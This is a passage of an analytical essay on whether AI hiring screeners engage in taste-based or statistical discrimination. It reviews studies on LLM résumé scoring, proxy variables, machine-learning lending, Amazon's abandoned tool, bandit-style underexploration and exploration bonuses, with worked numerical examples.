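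The fourth case is a language model trained to favor a group. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that, across 29 language models, female and Black candidates had an advantage and disabled candidates had a penalty. If a developer deliberately trained a model to add a bonus for some group, regardless of the rest of the application, that bonus would be the closest thing here to Becker's taste. But the developer would have chosen the bonus, while the employer would end up with any worse hires. The developer might also believe, perhaps correctly, that résumés understate the group's ability. Or nobody may have intended the bonus.

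Taste-based discrimination also need not involve hostility, although the word "taste" suggests it. Charles and Guryan mention a version of Becker's model in which employers favor their own group instead of disliking another, and the wage gap survives competition. Bohren and colleagues caution against equating taste-based discrimination with prejudice when the decision narrows a gap, since the motive may be fairness.

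### JobFair's rule

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, tried to separate taste from statistical discrimination in language models by shortening résumés. They took 300 real résumés from health care, finance and construction, removed hints of gender, and made three versions of each, labelled "male", "female" or not at all. Ten models scored each version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions against each other. The female versions ranked higher on average for all ten models, and for seven of them the gap was statistically significant in at least one industry.

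They then repeated this with random pieces making up about 10%, 40% and 60% of each résumé, and fitted

$$\text{rank gap} = \alpha + \beta \log(\text{number of words})$$

By their rule, a gap is statistical if it changes with the amount of text and taste-based if it stays constant. They concluded that the gaps in eight of the ten models were entirely taste-based.

The results don't support that conclusion, though the idea is sensible because it resembles the information test. Under the rule, a gap counts as constant whenever the test fails to detect a change. Because they ran about 100 tests, Wang and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0005, which reduces false findings of change but also makes a classification of "taste" more likely. At the conventional cutoff of 0.05, the gap changed significantly with length in six models, not two. The most awkward example is GPT-4o, whose $\beta$ of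 0.0655 was about as large as Claude-3-Sonnet's −0.066 but in the other direction, so the female advantage grew as the résumé got longer. Wang and colleagues classified Claude-3-Sonnet's changing gap as statistical and GPT-4o's as taste.

Their measure of taste, $\alpha$, also doesn't match the theory, in which taste is what remains when the employer knows everything about an applicant. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so $\alpha$ is the gap the equation implies for a one-word résumé. For Claude-3-Sonnet, $\alpha$ is 0.55, while the actual gap on full résumés averages about 0.13 ranks. GPT-4o had the largest actual gap, about 0.45, but its $\alpha$ is only 0.06.

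Even with better statistics, the rule would misclassify some cases. A constant gap can still be statistical if the model uses gender to infer something that résumés never mention, such as how long the applicant will stay. Taste-based discrimination can also produce a changing gap. In the table above, the employer with a dislike worth 5 points demands 10 extra points on one test but 6.25 on the average of four. And random pieces of a résumé are not repeated readings of the same signal, because one may cover education and the next a job.

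Changing specific qualifications is probably more informative than changing the length. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) estimated how much weight a language model gave to each attribute of a candidate. They found little average discrimination against minority groups, but the model weighted signals of productivity differently for different groups. This matches Aigner and Cain's case of a test that is noisier for one group, but it doesn't prove that the model's scores rest on anything like a belief about noise.

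### Does accuracy excuse it?

Kasy objects to the way economists and computer scientists use these distinctions. In one hypothetical case, a company promotes the employees an algorithm predicts will add most to profits. The algorithm passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, because it predicts that Lakisha is more likely to have children and Jamal more likely to care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the algorithm isn't biased, since it maximizes profits as intended. In a second hypothetical case, a university's algorithm uses different cutoffs to partly correct the underrepresentation of minority students, and an auditor finds it biased.

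Both verdicts follow from defining bias as a departure from what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. Kasy argues that fairness, defined this way, protects the employer's interests rather than the disadvantaged group's. False beliefs about a group count as bias, but true ones never do, however much acting on them harms its members. The model that predicts sales to prejudiced customers counts as unbiased, and the language model trained to favor a group counts as biased even if that group is badly off. Kasy would instead ask how a decision rule changes the distribution of people's welfare, giving more weight to those who have less.

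This is a strong objection to treating "accurate" as a synonym for "fair", but not to the classification itself. Someone who wants to reduce inequality still needs to know whether a gap comes from dislike, false belief or accurate inference, because different measures work on each, and Kasy accepts this use of the concepts. The welfare approach also requires contested choices about whose welfare counts and how much, and it doesn't settle whether an employer should have to make up for inequalities that began in, say, schools.

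Better prediction makes the disagreement sharper. Kasy shows that as an employer's profits approach what it could earn with perfect knowledge, several standard measures of fairness are nearly satisfied, because the employer makes hardly any mistakes about either group. Suppose B really does average 90 and the employer wants people above 105. With the original test, it hires about 24% of A and 2% of B. With a perfect test, it hires 31% of A and 7% of B and makes no mistakes. There is then no bias under the profit-based definition, although an applicant from A is still more than four times as likely to be hired.

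## Does minimizing prediction error entail statistical discrimination?

Phelps's employer discriminates because doing so reduces its mistakes. Vendors usually train a screener to make as few mistakes as possible, so it seems the screener will discriminate too unless someone prevents it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) puts software in the place of Phelps's employer in this way.

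The mathematics behind this argument is correct. But the argument also relies on assumptions about the employer's data, and some of them often fail.

### The argument

Let $Y$ be the outcome the model predicts, $X$ everything it observes about an applicant other than group, and $G$ the applicant's group. Write $m$ for the average outcome among people who share the same $X$ and the same $G$. The average squared error of any prediction $f$ then splits into two parts:

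$$E[(Y-f)^2] = E[(Y-m)^2] + E[(m-f)^2]$$

The first part comes from differences among people who look identical in the data, so no model can reduce it. The second part is zero only if $f$ equals $m$ for everyone. The most accurate model therefore predicts that each applicant will have the average outcome of people in the same group with the same features. If members of A and B with identical features have different average outcomes, the model gives them different predictions.

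An employer that ignores group membership gives up some accuracy. In the earlier example of Phelps's formula, where the groups average 100 and 90 and a test score gets a weight of 0.5, the average squared error is 50. If the groups are the same size and the employer must use one straight-line rule for both, the error rises to about 56. If the employer uses the average of four tests, ignoring group membership raises the error only from 20 to 20.8. With four tests, the predicted gap between equal scorers in the two groups shrinks from 5 points to 2, but the accuracy gained by using group membership shrinks by much more because the errors are squared. An employer that only cares about accuracy therefore gains very little from using a small group difference.

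The conclusion that a screener will statistically discriminate needs four premises:

- The training target measures productivity.
- Group membership is still informative once the model has the applicant's other features.
- The model has access to group membership or to proxies for it.
- Nothing constrains how the model uses them.

The algebra works for any outcome, so a model trained on a poor measure of productivity, such as the decisions of prejudiced managers, will also use group membership, but to predict that measure rather than productivity. The argument doesn't apply directly to a language model that an employer simply asks to rate résumés, since its developer didn't train it to predict job performance.

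### When other evidence makes group irrelevant

The premise most open to challenge is that group membership stays informative. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of applicants, and that in both groups those who pass a work sample have an average productivity of 70 and those who fail average 50. In group A 60% pass, and in group B 30% do. An employer without the work sample should expect 62 from an applicant in A and 56 from one in B. If it requires an expected productivity of at least 60, it hires everyone from A and no one from B. An employer with the results should expect 70 from those who passed and 50 from those who failed, and group membership adds nothing to its estimate. It hires everyone who passed, so a third of its hires come from B, and the average productivity of all its hires is 70 instead of 62.

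The work sample can make group useless as a predictor even though people who pass may still vary a great deal in productivity. In Phelps's formula, group keeps some weight until the test has no noise, because the test is an imperfect measure of everything that differs between the groups. Here the work sample measures the only thing that makes the groups differ, so group adds no further information. A screener that measures the right skill may therefore end statistical discrimination sooner than the formula suggests. However, the average estimates for the two groups are still 62 and 56, and the pass rates of 60% and 30% would fall well short of the four-fifths guideline.

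Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that an applicant's true value depends only on a list of features, not on group membership, and that fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that lead to high values. An employer that knows all the features has no use for group membership. They then simplify the evaluation by leaving out some features and giving everyone who matches on the rest the same average score. Under their definitions, any simplification that lumps together people of different value makes group membership useful again, and using it reduces the disadvantaged group's share of those selected. Their example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. If fewer disadvantaged applicants write strong essays because their schools had less money, the college now has a reason to count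 disadvantage against an applicant.

They also prove that some more complex rule always selects better applicants than the simplified one, and more of them from the disadvantaged group. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that easier prediction will reduce discrimination, but it shows only that such a rule exists. The next variable a vendor adds may not move the screener toward it.

New evidence can make group informative where it wasn't before. Suppose the work sample has the same pass rates, but A and B both average 60 because members of B make up for their lower pass rate with some strength that the sample doesn't measure. Without the sample, the employer has no reason to consider group. With it, the best estimates for applicants who pass are 68 in A and 74 in B, and for those who fail, 48 in A and 54 in B. The most accurate model would therefore add 6 points for members of B. So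 minimizing error can favor the group that does worse on the visible credentials.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's assumption that true value never depends on group also fails for some outcomes employers care about, such as sales to prejudiced customers. Group membership will help predict those outcomes no matter what work sample the employer uses.

### Deleting the group variable

Suppose group does remain informative, and the employer deletes it from the data. Groups A and B are the same size and average 60 and 50. In B, 80% of people live in the north, compared with 20% of A, and location itself has no effect on productivity. A model that sees location but not group predicts

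$$0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 60 = 52 \ \text{for the north}, \qquad 0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 60 = 58 \ \text{for the south}$$

The average prediction is 56.8 for A and 53.2 for B. Deleting the group variable reduces the gap in average predictions from 10 points to 3.6, but the predictions still reflect some of the difference between the groups because they now depend on address. Members of A who live in the north average 60, like the rest of their group, but the model predicts 52 for them, which is 8 points too low. For members of B in the south, it predicts 8 points more than their group's average.

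The model treats applicants from the same place alike, whether they belong to group A or group B. It still relies on the difference between the groups' averages, because northerners and southerners would get the same score if those averages were equal.

A cutoff can also turn a modest gap in predictions into a large gap in selection rates. An employer that requires a prediction of 55 accepts every southerner and rejects every northerner, so it accepts 80% of A and 20% of B.

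The remaining gap depends on how well the proxy predicts group membership. If the proxy is related to productivity only through group membership, the gap in average predictions equals the original gap times the share of variation in group membership that the proxy explains. Here, location explains 36% of that variation.

| Share of B and of A in the north | Predictions for north and south | Gap in average predictions | Markdown for members of A in the north |
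|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 55 and 55 | 0 | 5 |
| 60% and 40% | 54 and 56 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 80% and 20% | 52 and 58 | 3.6 | 8 |
| 95% and 5% | 50.5 and 59.5 | 8.1 | 9.5 |

A weak proxy transmits very little of the gap. As the proxy improves, the results approach those of a model that uses group openly, except for people whose location doesn't match their group. There are fewer of these people as the proxy improves, but those who belong to A are treated worse and worse. A real screener has hundreds of variables. Each may be a weak proxy, but together they can predict group much better than any one of them.

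### Prince and Schwarcz's claim

Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that proxy discrimination is "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids AI from using a trait that predicts the outcome and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. Banning the obvious proxies makes the software rely on less obvious ones. A model without genetic test results might use television viewing or spending habits instead, and it will get better at this as it receives more data.

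They count a variable as a proxy only if its usefulness comes at least partly from its link with the forbidden trait; harming a group is not enough. A proxy should therefore lose some or all of its predictive power once the model includes that trait, and location in the example loses all of it. If people in the north were less productive because they had longer commutes, location would still predict productivity among members of the same group. That part of its weight would not be proxy discrimination, even though it hurt B more.

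In their account, a model's likelihood of using proxies depends on why the trait predicts the outcome. The trait may cause the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease causes the disease. Or it may stand in for something hard to measure, as sex in car insurance partly reflects how carefully young people drive. They argue that proxy discrimination is inevitable in both cases, although in the insurance example it may stop once insurers can record direct evidence of how carefully people drive, such as sudden braking.

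The trait may also be a proxy for something measurable that is missing from the model's data. Suppose a job requires height, the data don't include it, and the law forbids using sex. A model might then use applicants' Netflix viewing to infer sex, and sex to infer height. Prince and Schwarcz call this the AI parallel to statistical discrimination, but they do not claim that this kind of proxy discrimination is inevitable. If the model had applicants' heights, it would not need their sex or their Netflix viewing. They expect such discrimination to become less common as employers add data, though it will continue wherever an employer leaves the better data out.

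Their claim is therefore narrower than it first appears, and in hiring it depends on whether anyone can measure what group membership is a proxy for. An employer that uses group membership to guess at a skill can test the skill instead, but measuring in advance whether someone will stay for five years is much harder. Prince and Schwarcz mention hours worked and total sales as outcomes that sex, race, age or disability can predict directly, and their stronger claim may apply to these outcomes.

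Calling statistical discrimination "inevitable" also leaves its size unspecified. A model trained to minimize error will put some weight on any proxy that improves its predictions, but the table shows that a weak proxy transmits little. *On the Direction of Discrimination* (2018) states the two conditions more cautiously, saying that minimizing error can produce unequal effects when a sensitive attribute is valuable for prediction and the model can approximately infer it from other variables. Researchers can measure both conditions.

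### How much a résumé reveals

Résumés contain a good deal of information about gender. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, used 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms. They matched men and women with similar degrees, fields, skills and experience, and trained models to predict the applicant's gender. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. After they removed names, email addresses, hobbies and words such as "waitress", a simple model that counted words reached 0.75 and a more advanced language model reached 0.82. Among applicants for the same job, the language model reached 0.80.

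Location in the north–south example would also have an AUC of 0.80. This suggests that a model given anonymous résumés could pass on roughly a third of any difference between men and women that remained in the outcome. The comparison is only approximate, because two proxies with the same AUC can explain somewhat different shares of the variation in group membership.

Other characteristics may be harder to detect. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real applicant profiles, giving each profile 40 different names. They then removed the names and neutralized gendered job titles. A simple classifier could still predict the gender of the original name, with an AUC of 0.90 for résumés written by GPT-4o-mini and 0.92 for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It barely beat chance at distinguishing résumés written for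 Turkish names from those written for German names. The word most predictive of gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more often for women.

Leininger and colleagues point out that a screener will not necessarily use gender just because software can recover it. The word *Fachkraft* can help a model predict a person's work only by indicating gender. If women and men with the same other features do equally well on the training target, the most accurate model gives the word no weight, however clearly it identifies women. The evidence on résumés therefore supports the premise that proxies are available, at least for gender, but leaves open whether they improve prediction.

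In their second experiment, Parasurama and Sedoc trained a model to predict which applicants got a callback, then deleted words from the test résumés, starting with those that revealed most about gender. Deleting roughly 10,000 terms lowered the AUC for predicting gender to about 0.7 without making the callback predictions any worse. This suggests that the most gendered words contributed little to predicting callbacks. It is weak evidence that gender was irrelevant, since plenty of gendered information remained at 0.7. They also didn't retrain the gender model after each deletion, and a retrained model might have found more.

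### Better predictions without proxies

The most informative test of how much proxies matter comes from lending. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied what would happen if US mortgage lenders replaced traditional statistics with machine learning. Writing about an earlier draft for the economics site VoxEU, they describe using about 10 million loans made between 2009 and 2013. They predicted default both with logistic regression and with more flexible methods such as a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can pick up nonlinear relationships and interactions that logistic regression misses. None of these models used race.

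Borrowers gained if the random forest rated them less likely to default than the logistic regression did. About 65% of white and Asian borrowers gained, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

Two explanations are possible. The random forest might combine income, credit score and loan size in a way that reconstructs race, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. Or it might simply describe more accurately how those variables relate to default, in a way that happens to hurt groups with certain incomes or credit scores. They call this flexibility.

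A more flexible model can hurt a group without inferring anything about it. Suppose that in both groups, applicants with no experience average 40 on the outcome being predicted, those with one year average 58 and those with two years average 64, and that a third of all applicants are at each level. The best straight line predicts 42, 54 and 66. A flexible model gets all three averages right, so it lowers the estimates for people with no experience or two years by 2 points and raises the estimate for those with one year by 4. A third of each group has two years of experience. In group B, half have none and a sixth have one year, while in group A, half have one year and a sixth have none. Switching to the flexible model therefore lowers B's average prediction by 1 point and raises A's by 1, which widens the gap by 2 points. Yet everyone with the same experience gets the same accurate estimate,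 and knowing their group would not improve it.

To separate the two explanations, Fuster and colleagues first let the logistic regression use race, then replaced it with a random forest that also used race. If the new technology worked mainly by reconstructing race, most of the gain in accuracy should have come from adding race in the first step. In the earlier draft, that step accounted for less than 10% of the gain on each of three measures of accuracy. The order of the steps affected the numbers but not the overall result.

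If anything, this method should overstate the role of race. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result implies that group membership can improve a simple model's predictions even when it has no bearing on the outcome. In the experience example, adding group would improve the straight line's predictions, because the line underestimates A by 1 point on average and overestimates B by 1. Likewise, a flexible model using only income and credit scores might achieve some of the improvement that Fuster and colleagues credit to race.

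A factor that accounts for a small share of the accuracy may account for a larger share of the inequality, since squared error gives little weight to small differences between groups. But the published paper also finds, in a simple model of the credit market, that machine learning increases disparities in interest rates both between and within groups, and it attributes these changes primarily to flexibility. In the earlier draft, however, the new technology improved disadvantaged groups' access to loans.

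### From mortgages to hiring

The study shows that better prediction can widen a gap between groups mostly for reasons other than statistical discrimination. An auditor who finds that a new screener has worse results for some group should not assume that the screener has inferred group membership. It may have learned that a credential common in that group is less predictive than people thought.

The mortgage numbers probably don't carry over to hiring. A mortgage model uses a modest set of financial variables, while a résumé has thousands of words, which can reveal gender even among people with similar qualifications. So a hiring model has more information from which to infer an applicant's group. Inferring group may also improve its predictions more, because a résumé is weaker evidence of how someone will work than income, credit history and loan size are of whether someone can repay.

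Lenders also have a fairly clear outcome to predict, which is whether a borrower repays, although they never learn what rejected applicants would have done. Employers often train their models on recruiters' decisions instead. If those recruiters favored men, gender will help predict their decisions even if it is unrelated to performance, and the share of accuracy that comes from inferring gender could be much larger than in the mortgage data.

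The improved access to loans is perhaps the result that applies least to hiring. A bank can lend to everyone it expects to repay, so better information about a safe borrower need not take a loan away from anyone else. An employer with one job and 200 applicants will reject 199 of them however accurate its screener is, so more accurate scores only change who gets the job.

Someone with a large set of hiring records could run the same two-step test. It would be most useful if the model predicted an outcome such as performance or length of employment, and if the test covered both a screener that uses only résumés and one that also uses work samples. If adding group membership substantially improved the résumé model's predictions but barely improved those of the model with work samples, that would be good evidence that easily obtained information about individuals was replacing inference from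 groups.

### How much data it takes to use a group difference

Even a screener with no constraints on its use of group membership learns from a finite number of people, which limits how accurately it can estimate differences between groups. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 among otherwise similar applicants, and the training data contain 200 members each of groups A and B. An estimate of the difference between the groups will typically be off by about 1 point. If the true difference is smaller than that, using the estimate adds more error on average than ignoring group does. With 20,000 people in each group, the typical error falls to 0.1, so using the estimate reduces error on average even if the true difference is only half a point.

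Model builders usually automate this trade-off with penalties like the one in Li and colleagues' logistic regression. A small firm's model may therefore ignore a difference between groups that a large vendor's model would use.

The same penalties remove weak evidence about individuals. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that machine learning methods routinely choose simpler models to avoid fitting accidents in the data, and in their model this simplification is what gives an employer a reason to use group membership. More training data thus lets a screener detect smaller differences between groups, but also learn details that could make those differences irrelevant, provided the application contains them. A vendor that adds another million résumés of the same kind will estimate group differences more precisely, but it won't learn how applicants would perform on a work-sample test they haven't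 taken.

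## Screeners trained on employers' own records

An employer's records don't show how rejected applicants would have done in the job. Often they also show little about how hired applicants did, because the recorded outcome is a manager's decision. A model can fit these records closely and still be wrong about who would do the job well.

### Predicting what managers chose

Li and colleagues trained their model only on applicants the company had interviewed, but they describe two other training targets that vendors commonly use. One is whether the recruiter decided to interview the applicant, which is convenient because it exists for every applicant. The other is whether the applicant was hired, which counts everyone who never got an interview as a failure.

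A screener's predictions depend heavily on which outcome and which applicants it is trained on. Suppose recruiters interview 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 10 of 100 from group B, and the company hires half the interviewees from each group. A model trained on interview decisions predicts 40% for A and 10% for B. A model trained on hiring decisions predicts 20% and 5% if it counts applicants who weren't interviewed as failures, and 50% for both groups if it is trained only on interviewees. The first two models copy the recruiters' preference for A, whether that preference came from dislike, a false belief or a true one. The model trained only on interviewees avoids this, but it still copies any bias in the interviewers' decisions.

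Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known case. *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that the company began building the tool in 2014 and trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the tool didn't rate applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* adds that the company edited the tool to treat women-related terms as neutral, then dropped it by early 2017 because it might discriminate in other ways.

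The tool most likely penalized résumés containing the word "women's" because it copied past hiring choices, although the reports don't give its exact training target. A shortage of women in the data doesn't fully explain the penalty. If the women had succeeded as often as comparable men, the word would have predicted nothing, unless the tool simply rewarded résumés that looked like earlier ones. The tool's inferences also seem unlikely to have been accurate, since Arab News (2018), carrying the same Reuters story, reported that the results were almost random.

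### How a group stays unknown

Missing outcomes can mislead an employer even when every recorded outcome is an honest measure of performance. Suppose groups A and B are equally able, and performance in each averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The employer has hired 50 people from A and 4 from B. Its average for A is typically off by about 1.4 points, but its average for B is typically off by 5. By bad luck, the four people from B average 94. (They would average 94 or less about 12% of the time.)

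If applicants otherwise look alike, the employer keeps hiring from A. Its estimate for A becomes more precise, while its estimate for B stays at 94 because it hires no one else from B. Had the four averaged 106, the employer would have hired more people from B and the average would have drifted back toward 100. Early estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, but later hiring corrects only those that are too high.

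Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit," a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and each pull reveals only that machine's payout. Playing the machine with the best record so far, called exploitation, looks best for the next pull, but the gambler may never discover that a neglected machine pays more. Trying the others, called exploration, may reduce winnings now but improves later choices. In a contextual bandit problem, the gambler gets some information about each option before choosing, as an employer does from a résumé.

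Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, model a hiring market this way. Firms take turns hiring one worker each, and they share the records of everyone hired so far. A worker's skill is

$$\text{skill} = \theta \times \text{credentials} + \text{unpredictable error}$$

The true $\theta$, which measures how much credentials matter, is the same in both groups. But firms don't know that, and estimate $\theta$ separately for each group, because a recommendation letter, for example, might mean different things for different people. Each firm then hires the applicant with the highest estimated skill. Komiyama and Noda call it "perpetual underestimation" when no firm ever hires from a group again after an initial sample.

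They measure the harm by regret, the total predictable skill that firms lose by not always hiring the best applicant. Their main results depend on the number of applicants from each group:

- With one applicant from each group per opening, regret after $N$ hires grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt{N}$, so the average loss per hire shrinks toward zero.
- With one applicant from the minority and more than $\log_2 N$ from the majority, the chance of perpetual underestimation falls very slowly, if at all, as $N$ grows. Regret then grows roughly in proportion to $N$.

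$\log_2 N$ is about 10 for 1,000 hires and only about 20 for a million, so ordinary imbalances are enough. In simulations of 1,000 hires, perpetual underestimation was rare when the groups were the same size and became more common as the majority grew.

The number of rivals matters because an underestimated applicant gets hired only when everyone else looks weak. If estimated performance in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 10 within each group, an applicant from B who is marked down by 6 points beats a single rival from A about 34% of the time, so the employer soon learns its mistake. Against ten rivals, the applicant wins about 3% of the time, compared with 9% without the markdown. Firms in Komiyama and Noda's model can make a worse mistake by estimating that $\theta$ is close to zero for the minority. They then think its members' credentials mean almost nothing, so even the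 strongest applicant looks mediocre.

This is false inference, even though nobody in the model is prejudiced or starts with a stereotype. Onuchic attributes it to firms' short-sightedness. A firm that hired minority workers would bear the risk itself, while later firms would get most of the benefit of what it learned.

The result depends on estimating each group separately. A screener that gave credentials the same weight for everyone would use the many hires from A to assess applicants from B, which would be justified if the groups were alike. It could still underestimate people with a qualification that few of the employer's past hires had.

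### A bonus for uncertainty

Li and colleagues used their company's records to test what exploration would do in practice. They trained a model on the 48,719 applications from 2016 and 2017, which had led to 2,617 interviews. They had two screeners choose among the 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019, selecting as many people as the company's recruiters had. Black and Hispanic people submitted 13% of the applications in the data but made up under 5% of hires.

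The supervised screener, which works like most commercial ones, ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. Its predictions were modestly accurate, with an AUC of 0.64. The researchers retrained it after every 100 applicants, adding the known outcomes of those it had selected.

The other screener started from the same estimates but used

$$\text{score} = \text{estimated chance of being hired} + 1.96 \times \text{uncertainty}$$

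The uncertainty term is larger for applicants whose features are unusual in the training data. With a single yes-or-no feature that 5% of people have, the term is 19 times as large for those people as for everyone else. It shrinks for everyone as the data grow. An applicant with an estimate of 15% and an uncertainty of 6 points scores about 27 and gets the interview over one with an estimate of 20% and an uncertainty of 2 points, who scores about 24.

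| Who chose the interviewees | Share hired after interview | Black and Hispanic share | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Supervised screener | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Screener with uncertainty bonus | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Both screeners roughly tripled the recruiters' hiring yield, the share of interviewees who are hired. But the supervised screener more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic, while the screener with the bonus more than doubled that share.

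The company never interviewed most of the people the screeners chose, so the screeners' yields are estimates. Li and colleagues weighted the interviewed applicants to stand in for similar people who weren't interviewed. An interviewed applicant whose profile had a 5% chance of an interview counts as 20 people. This works only if recruiters had no useful information beyond what was in the data. Li and colleagues could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters could spot quality that the data missed, the strict ones should have picked better people than the lenient ones, but they did not.

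The advantage also appears among applicants the company interviewed, whose outcomes are known. When the supervised screener and a model of the recruiters' preferences disagreed about these applicants, the company had hired 17–20% of those the screener rated higher and 5–8% of those the recruiter model rated higher.

The supervised screener's treatment of Black and Hispanic applicants was probably accurate, to some extent, as a prediction of the company's own decisions. Black and Hispanic people made up about 9% of interviewees and under 5% of hires, so they were roughly half as likely as others to be hired after an interview, though the two figures cover slightly different periods. Declined offers don't seem to explain the gap, because a version of the screener trained only on whether the company made an offer selected even fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, under 2%. The more likely source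 is the interviewers' judgments, which covered "cultural fit" as well as technical skill. The data can't show whether the screener learned a difference in ability or the interviewers' tastes.

It is also hard to tell how much of the supervised screener's behavior was false inference. The screener with the bonus chose almost six times the share of Black and Hispanic applicants that the supervised screener did, and its yield was only 5 percentage points lower. If everyone else it chose had been hired at the supervised screener's rate of 32%, its Black and Hispanic choices would have been hired at about 11%. That is slightly better than the recruiters' overall yield, and it may be too low an estimate, because the bonus also favored unusual applicants from other groups. So the supervised screener rejected many people who would have been hired about as often as the recruiters' choices, but it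 may have been right to rank them below others.

The share of Black and Hispanic applicants chosen by the screener with the bonus did not fall over the 16 months, which suggests that these applicants did no worse than the screener had predicted. But the researchers could add an applicant's outcome to a screener's data only if recruiters had also interviewed that applicant. Both screeners therefore learned more slowly, and the bonuses stayed larger, than they would have in real use.

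Li and colleagues also ran a simulation in which Black applicants' chance of being hired rose steadily to 100%. The screener with the bonus detected the change quickly. The supervised screener took much longer because it rarely selected any Black applicants to learn from. It did catch up eventually, so this was a temporary version of Komiyama and Noda's trap.

### Learning from inconsistent recruiters

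Recruiters sometimes explore by accident. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) models a biased recruiter who repeatedly chooses between two applicants for one interview. For example, the applicant from B might pass the interview 60% of the time and the one from A 40%, but the recruiter prefers A. Noise in the recruiter's decisions, meaning irrelevant influences such as mood or the weather, sometimes tips the choice toward B.

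An engineer then trains a screener to predict job offers, counting everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. If the recruiter picks B with probability $q$, the screener learns a success rate of $0.6q$ for B and $0.4(1-q)$ for A. It then always picks the group with the higher rate.

| How often the recruiter picks B | Rate learned for B | Rate learned for A | Screener's choice | Recruiter's pass rate | Screener's pass rate |
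|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 40% | A | 40% | 40% |
| 30% of the time | 18% | 28% | A | 46% | 40% |
| 45% of the time | 27% | 22% | B | 49% | 60% |

A screener trained on the choices of a perfectly consistent recruiter only repeats the recruiter's bias. If the choices are slightly noisy, so that the recruiter occasionally picks B by chance, automation makes matters worse, because the screener eliminates those lucky choices without having learned from them. Once the recruiter picks B more than 40% of the time, the records contain enough successes from B for the screener to overturn the bias. Correcting a larger mistake takes less noise. If applicants from A passed only 10% of the time, the recruiter would need to pick B just over 14% of the time.

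The amount of noise required depends on the training target. A screener trained only on interviewees would learn the true pass rates, 60% for B and 40% for the other group, once it had data on enough people from B, even if the recruiter rarely picked them. But if interviewers unfairly fail more than a third of the applicants from B who deserve to pass, B's recorded pass rate falls below 40%. No amount of noise in choosing interviewees can then correct the bias, whichever target is used.

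Recruiters seem quite inconsistent. In Li and colleagues' data, a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency gave interviews at a 50% higher rate than one at the 25th percentile, after adjusting for the type of job. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, points out that experts may be a worse source of training data than other people if the experts' decisions contain too little noise.

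Cowgill also ran a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained a screener on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who received an offer. The screener used only information from résumés, which recruiters could also read. It scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave around 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, while recruiters assessed the rest as usual. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

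On their own, recruiters interviewed about half of the applicants the screener approved. The experiment gave interviews to another 30%, whom the recruiters would have rejected, and 37% of this group passed their interviews. Cowgill reports that the added applicants were 14% more likely to pass and get an offer than people whom both the screener and the recruiters chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, as measured by the code they added and deleted. The screener also led the company to hire more women, racial minorities, and people without referrals, elite degrees or previous experience.

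This is good evidence that a screener trained on human decisions can improve on them and need not copy all their biases, but weaker evidence that noise was the reason. In the 2020 draft, the sections on the role of noise and on which applicants benefited have headings but no text, and some comparisons have placeholders instead of numbers. Cowgill's 2026 CV doesn't list the paper among selected publications or papers under review. The experiment also only added interviews, so it can't show what would happen to low-scoring applicants if the company relied entirely on the screener.

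Cowgill's screener and the supervised screener in Li and colleagues' study both outperformed recruiters, but they had opposite effects on racial minorities. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues' screener used race and ethnicity, while models like Cowgill's generally do not. The recruiters in the two studies may also have differed. Cowgill shows that a screener can give a characteristic a negative weight and still help people who have it, if recruiters had penalized it more, and an auditor who looks only at the weights would miss this.

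Such an improvement may not last through later rounds of training. Once a company follows its screener consistently, its new records contain fewer of the chance decisions that revealed the recruiters' mistakes. The next model then has less to learn from, unless the company deliberately advances some applicants the screener would reject.

### Finding out what happened to everyone else

Researchers can also deal with missing outcomes by following applicants after they leave the hiring process. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), a field experiment, tracked applicants' later success in the labor market and found that an AI assessment predicted it substantially better than human recruiters did. This measure avoids the gap in a single firm's records because later employment can be observed even for people an employer rejects. But it still reflects other employers' decisions, so a prejudice common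 across the market could make a biased prediction look accurate.

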